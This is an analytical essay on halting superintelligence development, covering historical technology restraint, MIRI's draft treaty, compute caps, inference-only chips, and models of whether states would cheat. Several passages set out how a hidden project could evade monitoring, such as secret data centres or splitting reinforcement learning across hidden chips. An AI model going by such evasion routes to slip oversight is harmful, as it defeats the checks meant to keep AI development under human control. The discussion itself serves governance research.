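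Joy expected enforcement to be difficult, because inspectors struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work that looks similar. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, and outsiders could detect a test by its radioactivity. Companies would develop the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computers on an unprecedented scale. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

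The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's fears and had helped to inspire them, but he opposed giving up whole fields. He argued that doing so would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases, and would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. He added that nanotechnology was not a single project that somebody could cancel, since many laboratories with different goals were all making things smaller. Kurzweil quoted Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, with approval on how tightly the benefits and risks of technology are entangled, but rejected his conclusions and methods. Bostrom allows for the same problem when he imagines elastic bands between some of the balls in the urn, so that pulling one out drags others along.

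Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed a guideline asking nanotechnologists not to build things that can replicate in the natural environment, and Kurzweil endorsed it. He also liked a design in which self-replicating machines would have to get their instructions from a secure central server. He wrote that any disagreement between him and Joy was over the "granularity" of relinquishment.

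A halt on superintelligence falls between these positions. It is far narrower than giving up robotics, but it would stop the most important work of several very rich companies. The closest AI equivalent to the Foresight guideline is a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement. Even OpenAI thinks developers should not pursue such self-improvement until they can do it safely. Kurzweil's warning about driving research underground is less worrying for superintelligence than for viruses, at least for now, because a huge data centre is much harder to hide than a flask.

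Kurzweil also took comfort from computer viruses, which some people had feared would destroy computer networks. He estimated that the damage was less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefits. Viruses are a good precedent for dangers that people can meet repeatedly and learn from, but a poor one for a disaster that might allow no second attempt.

The philosopher Max More was harsher about Joy's proposal. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and argued that coercive enforcement would make it a "frightening dystopia". He pointed out that governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. But they failed only partially. As Bostrom notes, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Limiting superintelligence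 to nine states would be less reassuring, since each could lose control of its own system.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could correctly choose which technologies to give up. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him asking whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. If people can't answer that with decades of hindsight, he argued, they can hardly judge inventions in advance. But people don't always have to weigh every effect of a technology. They could see without a full study that the world would be better off without weaponised anthrax. Dertouzos's objection is more serious for AI, because AI's possible benefits are also enormous.

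### Does everything possible get invented?

Bostrom's doubts about relinquishment fit an older idea of his, the technological completion conjecture, which he discusses in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If this is true, halting the development of superintelligence can only delay it. Supporters of a pause can accept a delay, provided somebody uses it to solve alignment or improve governance, but a delay is not enough for supporters of a permanent ban.

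The conjecture is very hard to test because it sets no deadline. If nobody has built a technology after 50 years, a believer can always reply that somebody eventually will. The conjecture's practical importance also depends on how long "eventually" is, since a delay of several centuries would matter enormously to everyone who lived during it.

Ćirković thinks Bostrom dismisses restrictions on technology too quickly. He compares the problem to repairing his car when it breaks down. Repairing a car "in its general form" also looks hopeless, because a car has tens of thousands of parts, so the sensible response is to find a mechanic who knows which parts do what and which are likely to fail. Ćirković proposes a map of technologies that would give policymakers similar knowledge. He also objects that policing and governance deal with a dangerous technology only once it has appeared.

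Nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by its own inventions, so identifying every dangerous technology would be extremely difficult. The case for halting superintelligence does not require a complete list, because people have already identified the danger it poses.

Nielsen used to believe that societies should pursue basic science aggressively and ban only obviously harmful applications, such as leaded petrol. The vulnerable world hypothesis has led him to doubt that this policy can be right forever. But he notes that Bostrom does not explain how to make differential technological development profitable. Safety benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. One of Nielsen's suggestions is a tax on the dangers of AI, similar to a carbon tax. This would slow dangerous work without banning it, but setting the tax would require putting a price on a disaster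 that has never happened.

Nielsen also thinks warnings can backfire. He writes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several people with a strong interest in power to start what became the leading AI companies. Bostrom describes a similar case in biology, where public debate over whether to publish certain bird flu results drew more attention to them.

In his fragile world hypothesis, David Manheim argues that civilization could become fragile simply because its systems grow more complex, even if nobody invents a single devastating technology. If so, halting AI would leave much of the world's vulnerability in place.

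### Five cases of restraint

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the general moratorium with safety rules, stricter for riskier experiments. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

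The moratorium lasted about seven months, although some laboratories waited longer for the official rules. It did little harm beyond delaying research. The best-known breach came later, in 1977, when scientists in San Francisco trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the authorities had not yet certified. A journalist at Science made the breach public.

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy explains that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little military power. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, extended the ban to every country that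 joined.

The treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. American restraint has lasted more than half a century, but for much of that time it did not stop the Soviet programme.

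Restraint worked much better for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. Developing countries did so by 2010, helped by a fund that has spent around $4 billion. Manufacturers could sell other chemicals instead.

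Atmospheric measurements can reveal violations of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, investigators found factories using CFC-11 to make foam, and emissions fell after a crackdown. Bostrom acknowledges in note 53 that the protocol was a success, and contrasts it with the world's poor record on global warming.

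Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and the organisers of an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to do so before the safety problems were solved. In November 2018, just after a reporter found his trial in a public registry, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls who had since been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

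By 2025, the only other child publicly known to have been born from an edited embryo was a third from He's trial. Most families have lost little from this restraint, because parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested instead. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025 an American start-up announced it had raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing.

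Mirror bacteria are the most recent case and the closest to a Type-0 technology. Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed or right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed forms. Some researchers hoped to create mirror cells to make longer-lasting drugs, among other uses. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards that goal, warned in Science that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Researchers have given up little by holding back, and their restraint has hardly been tested, because the group thought nobody would be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade.

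### Restraint when the stakes are high

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three cases the group has investigated, including geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to limit global warming, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. None of these cases required anyone to give up a benefit as large as the one AI companies expect, though the estimates are only rough orders of magnitude.

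| Technology | Restraint since | Estimated value given up | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | 1974, when scientists proposed it | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | 1964, when a planned Californian plant was cancelled | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents served as warnings |
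| Vaccine challenge trials | 1974, when a US law created research ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Boards get blamed for harmful trials but not for harmful delays |

If these estimates are even roughly right, people sometimes resist very valuable technologies for decades, often without a treaty. This is evidence that economic pressure does not always overcome resistance. It is also a reason for supporters of a halt to be cautious, because resisting a feared technology that would have done more good than harm can lead to a great many deaths.

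The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks from the sums alone, because many of those who resisted would not have received the money. An ethics board earns nothing if a vaccine arrives sooner, and no company could collect most of the value of a cooler climate. AI developers and their investors expect to keep a large share of the value they create, and they would get it quickly. In a discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a commenter argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later. The commenter expects this to make regulation harder to win than it was for nuclear power.

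### What made restraint last

A good substitute was the biggest help in giving up earlier technologies. Refrigerator makers could switch from CFCs to other chemicals, and the United States could rely on other weapons. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, but a halt would be easier to accept if less powerful AI could deliver many of the same benefits. Governments could then ask companies to give up one product and let them stay in business, as they did with CFCs.

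Restraint was also easier to start when the researchers themselves asked for it. Berg and several of his co-signatories worked with recombinant DNA, and some of the people who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to make mirror cells. AI researchers are more divided about the danger, although some of the leading companies have called for a slower pace. The mirror biologists also gave their warning before anyone had built an industry on their work, whereas AI companies already have large revenues and many customers.

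How people discovered each breach also matters. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. He Jiankui wanted recognition and announced his work himself. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program, and outsiders needed an accident and a defector to learn about it. An AI company that broke a halt to sell a better product would eventually reveal itself, but a government that wanted superintelligence for its armed forces would have strong reasons to hide its work. An AI treaty without inspectors could therefore fail as the Biological Weapons Convention did.

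In all these cases, the world could also survive some cheating. The ozone layer continued to recover despite several years of illegal CFC-11 emissions. He Jiankui's experiment exposed three children to unknown risks but did not endanger everyone else. Even the Soviet programme, which was far more dangerous, did not lead to biological war. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a single breach could kill everyone, so a halt would have to be far more reliable than any of these bans.

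## How would a global halt work, and how long could it hold?

Developers train leading AI models on thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few companies can make. Most plans for a global halt therefore involve controlling the chips. They also have to account for researchers who keep finding ways to do the same training with less computing power.

### Pausing, pacing and prohibiting

People who want to slow or stop AI development ask for different things. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter, quoted in Nautilus, asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies carried on. A pause of fixed length is easy to explain, but it ends on schedule whether or not the danger has passed.

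On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter that asked for less than a halt. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories believe that AI companies are close to fully automating their own research, and that this would be dangerous. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch, including Dario Amodei. The total later passed 1,300, according to IFP, a think tank that assessed the letter.

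Amodei went further in September in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But in the same week, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, advised, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

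Other campaigners want a prohibition. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite this statement and present their plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as a way to carry out its demand. ControlAI, a campaign group, lobbies lawmakers for a similar ban. Such a ban would end only when both conditions were met, so it could last for decades.

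The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, when the world might be ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor describes the core of the group's plan as a temporary pause that the United States and China would observe together.

### An off switch and a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, distinguishes the ability to stop AI development from the decision to do so. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), uses "off switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to restrict dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Governments would use the switch to impose a halt, but they could build it years earlier.

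The distinction matters politically because people who disagree about the danger can still agree to build the capacity to impose a halt. Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 2 per cent might oppose a halt today but still want governments to be able to impose one if the evidence of danger grew stronger. The employees came close to asking for this capacity in their letter of July 2026.

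*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what governments would need to keep a global halt possible. They would have to know where the large groups of AI chips are and who receives new ones, and be able to check what the chips are being used for. They would also need the power to forbid very large training runs, and to restrict research that would make the forbidden training easier to do or to hide. Setting this up might take years, so a government that started only once it was convinced of the danger might be too late.

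An off switch also has to cover more than training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes between restricting training, post-training (further training of an existing model) and inference (running a finished model). If a halt starts before anyone has trained a dangerous model, people can keep using existing models freely. A later halt would be more intrusive, because authorities would have to control who runs the dangerous model and for what, perhaps even on small groups of chips.

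MIRI wants governments to use the switch as well as build it, because it thinks only a long moratorium may leave enough time to make superintelligence safe. It suggests the United States could begin with a short unilateral pause, since most frontier development happens there. But governments that build the switch first could treat it as a substitute for deciding whether to halt development. If they never agree on what would make them use it, companies could develop superintelligence in fully monitored data centres.

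### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and Abecassis work on MIRI's technical governance team, which published a draft agreement for an international halt in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the halt, and Scher and colleagues expect that the two could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft's fifteen articles. Its main limits are measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations a computer does) and in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

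| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Post-training an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips together outside a monitored facility | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Prohibited |

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained around 30 models with more than 10^25. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another on the same scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

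Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. If each does 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A group that stayed just under the chip limit could therefore break the training cap only slowly. It could go faster by linking many small clusters in different places, so the draft also restricts research into distributed training.

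An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. Under it, a technical body would track the chips, inspect facilities and update the limits. Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computing required. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site, and the technical body could pause it if it found something alarming.

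Authorities would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also think a voluntary register would fail, because China and America would each assume the other was hiding chips.

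The most unusual part is a ban on research into more efficient AI chips and into methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work, few enough for authorities to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

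A state accused of a violation would have five days to answer. If the Council confirmed the violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft allows narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence as a last resort. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

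These penalties would work much better against a small country than against the two leaders, the United States and China. Each could block a finding against itself because the Council decides unanimously, and neither could safely bomb the other's data centres. If one cheated, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services to detect it and on the threat of resuming development to stop it. The draft partly allows for this by committing both countries to run their own checks. Governments could also abuse the power the draft would give them at home.

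MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. They could start by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure and by tracking chips within their own borders. Next they could warn each other of large training runs, then jointly test inspection methods, and finally agree to binding limits.

Other plans set the limits much higher. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives as an example a cap of 10^27 FLOP for training a model, a thousand times MIRI's, and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The US government would immediately ask companies to respect the training cap, and could lift it if other countries refused to follow. These limits would disrupt the industry much less, but would leave much less room for error if a dangerous model turned out to need only 10^26 FLOP to train.

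### Chips that can run models but not train them

Inspectors would have an easier job if chips were bad at training AI models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but lack some of the operations that training requires.

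The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who helped write the paper, explained the plan to Nautilus. In the first years, inspectors would have to register existing training chips and check that nobody was training new models on them. As inference-only chips became plentiful, countries would phase out the old ones. After that, a country that wanted to restart the race would first have to make new training chips, which would be slow and hard to hide.

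The plan relies on a chip supply chain that depends on very few companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors those machines need. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026), writing in Mint, note that a single machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. China has worked hard to build its own supply chain, but according to Fithian it still depends on foreign components. A few governments could therefore control the world's supply of training chips.

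Under this plan people could still use AI at work and companies could still sell it. Some chips might have one approved model built permanently into their circuits. Such chips exist already, but few customers want hardware that becomes obsolete when the next model comes out a few months later. During a pause there would be no next model, so these chips would be a better investment. Eichengreen and colleagues would also allow a few internationally governed centres to keep training chips for declared research. They note that the companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolies unless governments regulated them.

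MIRI's draft and the hardwired pause could be combined. The draft allows existing chips to stay in use, so Scher and colleagues concede that a country that openly broke the agreement might build superintelligence before the others could react. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The hardwired pause would provide some of that protection without giving up today's AI.

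### Could anyone cheat?

Fithian argues that secret training would be difficult, mainly because of its scale. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, in a data centre larger than Central Park. A cheater would have to carry out a training run of that scale while pretending to use the chips for other work. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

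Engineers might still find ways to train models on inference chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years, but warns that people could adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. Those chips were not designed to prevent training, however. The study notes that others may already be useless for training because they carry out operations in a rigid order. A chip with one model built into its circuits would be even harder to misuse.

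Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference, because the model's attempts at a task are inference and only the adjustments made to it afterwards are strictly training. A cheater could try to run the attempts on permitted chips and make the adjustments on a few hidden ones. This would work if the permitted chips could load any model, but not if they were restricted to approved models, because they could not run the adjusted version.

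Secret data centres are a bigger problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. This matters more for research than for training, because a hidden group would need relatively few chips to run an existing model that could help it invent better algorithms. One proposed safeguard is software that scans all prompts to AI models and all their responses for signs of forbidden research. The scanning would have to cover nearly every significant group of chips in the world to give much confidence, and users would lose a good deal of privacy.

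Some critics also think that reliable methods for checking what a chip is doing are years away, and Fithian agrees that the tools are unfinished. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that governments could start by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work records. Inspectors with that access would probably notice a large forbidden project. This seems the quickest way to begin, although it would do nothing about undeclared laboratories.

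Under both MIRI's draft and the hardwired pause, inspectors would count chips and operations, which is much easier than measuring how capable a model is. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* makes the more basic objection that a pause would fail because capability cannot be measured from outside, and argues that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead. Neither proposal requires that measurement, but the objection does identify a risk in counting, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

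### How fast a compute cap wears out

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same level of ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations required has fallen by about two-thirds each year. A fixed cap on computing therefore allows increasingly capable models.

Let *C* be the cap, and let *F* be the number of operations it would take to train a dangerous model with the methods available when the halt begins. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a run at the cap after *t* years is worth as much as a run of *C* × *g*^*t* at the start. The cap stops working when this equals *F*, so it lasts for

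*t* = ln(*F* / *C*) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

Suppose training a dangerous model would now take 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times MIRI's cap of 10^24. At a rate of 3, meaning the compute needed falls to a third each year, the cap lasts ln(500) ÷ ln(3), or about 5.7 years. The other rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how much this time depends on the speed of research.

| Yearly progress (*g*) | How long the cap lasts |
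|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.3 years |
| 3 | 5.7 years |
| 6 | 3.5 years |
| 16 | 2.2 years |
| 60 | 1.5 years |

A higher cap runs out sooner. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 is above 5 × 10^26, so in this example it would permit the dangerous run on the first day. But *F* is a guess, and if a dangerous model needed 100 times as much computing as supposed here, MIRI's cap would last almost ten years at a rate of 3, and Aguirre's would last about 3.5 years.

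The formula also assumes steady progress, which may be wrong. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind nearly all of today's language models), cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2. At the usual rate of threefold a year, that is about 1.8 years of progress at once. A similar discovery during a halt would shorten the 5.7 years to 3.9, perhaps with little warning. But some improvements may help very large training runs more than small ones, in which case the cap would last longer than the formula predicts.

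Authorities could respond by lowering the limits. To keep the same protection at a rate of 3, they would have to cut every limit to a third each year, including the one on unmonitored chips. After four years, that limit would have fallen from 16 H100s to a fifth of one. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so by then a good home computer could be over the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's own computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

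This explains why MIRI would restrict research as well as chips. A research ban cannot change *C* or *F*, but it can reduce *g*. If it cut yearly progress from 3 to 1.5, the cap in the example would last more than 15 years instead of less than 6. Some of that reduction might happen without a ban, because researchers test new methods by training models, and a cap would limit the size of their tests. But they could still use existing models to look for better methods, which could raise *g* again.

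The hardwired pause has the same weakness, and Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that its length depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, it grows by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. Training a model like Astra would then take two chips instead of 100,000. That alone would not be a disaster, because Astra is already on the market. But if a dangerous model needed 100 times as much computing as Astra, about 170 chips would be enough. That many chips would be easy to hide, so a ten-year pause probably needs limits on research too.

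### Would both sides keep the agreement?

A halt could also fail before the cap lost its effect, if either country believed the other could cheat and win. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models this problem for a leader and a follower who agree to pause. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so catching up would take 12 months instead of six.

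Those 12 months give the leader time to discover a secret project and respond. In Gan's model, though, both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project would therefore go faster the later it began. If the follower started one two years into the pause, it could catch up in 5.7 months. As the time to respond shrinks, each country has to watch its rival more closely, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

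| Conditions in Gan's example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation fails from the start |

Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about how much each country values winning and avoiding a catastrophe. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would have far less reason to cheat. The model also counts only the direct cost of monitoring. It leaves out the risk that inspectors would learn military secrets. Other researchers have suggested that this risk is one reason arms control is rare.

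The result is a serious challenge for plans such as the AI Futures Project's, in which the two countries would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, because five years is almost twice as long as the best case in the table. But the time a pause can hold is limited because computing power keeps growing, and governments could stop that growth. If factories made no more training chips, as under the hardwired pause, a secret project in the second year would have no more of them than one in the first, though better algorithms would still speed it up.

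Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan's reasoning suggests that this is too short, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar view from different evidence. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and benefit from leaks, so they would have less to follow if American companies slowed down.

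ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without losing its lead, and need not wait for a treaty. This conclusion applies to moderate restrictions and delayed releases, not to a halt lasting years. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes a stronger first step for the American government, a temporary ban on companies improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. A simple way to enforce the ban would be to require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The group sees the ban as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

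### Where governments stood in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, had agreed to slow down. President Trump refused to give up the American lead, and officials in Beijing accused the Americans of a hypocritical Cold War tactic, according to Raphael Kahan's *Silicon Valley wants to rein in AI. Trump and China refuse to stop* (2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet. The accusation is understandable, because if everyone slowed down, China would stay behind.

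Chinese experts outside government have objected too. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that AI researchers in China had rejected Sam Altman and Dario Amodei's calls to slow advanced development, and preferred safeguards against particular dangers. Their view makes it less likely that Chinese scientists will press for a halt as the American employees did in July.

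After Trump and President Xi met in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI. IFP recommends that American officials use it to draw up joint guidelines for handling rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This would be a step towards an off switch without requiring either side to promise a halt.

Some of the preparation could begin without China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its existing limits on selling chips abroad. Officials would check where the chips are, who is using them and for what. The same checks could later help monitor an international agreement, so a government that wanted only to keep chips from its rivals would still build part of what it needed for a halt.

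The American government has already shown that it can stop a company quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Fortune reports that export controls kept the models offline for several weeks, and that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders applied to finished models, not to training. Anthropic pointed out that competitors' systems could already reproduce the weakness that had worried officials, so suspending one company's models removed little of the danger.

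Holliday told Nautilus that the hardest part of a hardwired pause may be finding the political will. He thinks that will could emerge within months if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled important infrastructure. MIRI also thinks a crisis or near miss might prompt governments to act. They would then need chip registers, trained inspectors and a draft treaty immediately, but in late 2026 they had only the draft treaty.

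## When is delay worth its cost?

Even a halt that governments could enforce might do more harm than good. As Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might be able to save most of them. Each year of delay could therefore mean up to about 60 million preventable deaths, but it might also give researchers time to keep a misaligned superintelligence from killing everyone.

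### A break-even rule

Suppose launching superintelligence would either kill everyone or end death from disease and ageing. Let *p* be the probability that it kills everyone if developers launch now, *m* the fraction of people who die in a year, and *d* the amount by which a year's delay would lower *p*.

If developers launch now, each person has a probability of 1 − *p* of enjoying the benefits. If they wait, a person has to survive the year, with probability 1 − *m*, and then survive the launch, with probability 1 − *p* + *d*. Waiting is better if

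(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*.

When *m* is small, this is almost the same as

*d* > *m*(1 − *p*).

About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points (0.0075 × 0.8). The death rate is multiplied by 0.8, the chance that the launch goes well, because people who die during the delay lose the benefits only in that case.

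| Risk if launched now | Cut needed from a year's delay | Cut as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 points | 74% |
| 5% | 0.71 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.75% |

Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent should therefore welcome a delay even if it reduces the risk only slightly, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent should want one only if researchers could remove three quarters of the risk in a year. Expert estimates extend beyond this range. People who agree on *p* can still disagree about *d*, which nobody has measured. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, *d* would be zero and the delay would cause deaths without reducing the risk.

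The rule also assumes that survivors gain everything and the dead get nothing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, those who died while waiting would lose much less than under the rule, while a catastrophe would still deprive a child of a whole ordinary life. A smaller cut in risk would then be enough to justify delay. The same would be true if a catastrophe could be worse than death, for example by leaving most people in permanent servitude.

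Other changes make delay harder to justify. A war or pandemic during the wait would raise *m*. Impatience raises the cut needed to justify delay, from 0.6 points to about 3 if people value a benefit 3 per cent less for each year they wait and care only about life after a successful launch.

People also differ widely from the average. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a year's delay would have to reduce it by 4 percentage points to be in the interest of a patient with a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year. For a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07 per cent, a reduction of less than 0.06 points would be enough. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay for society.

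### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If a launch succeeds, they permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 more years on average. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

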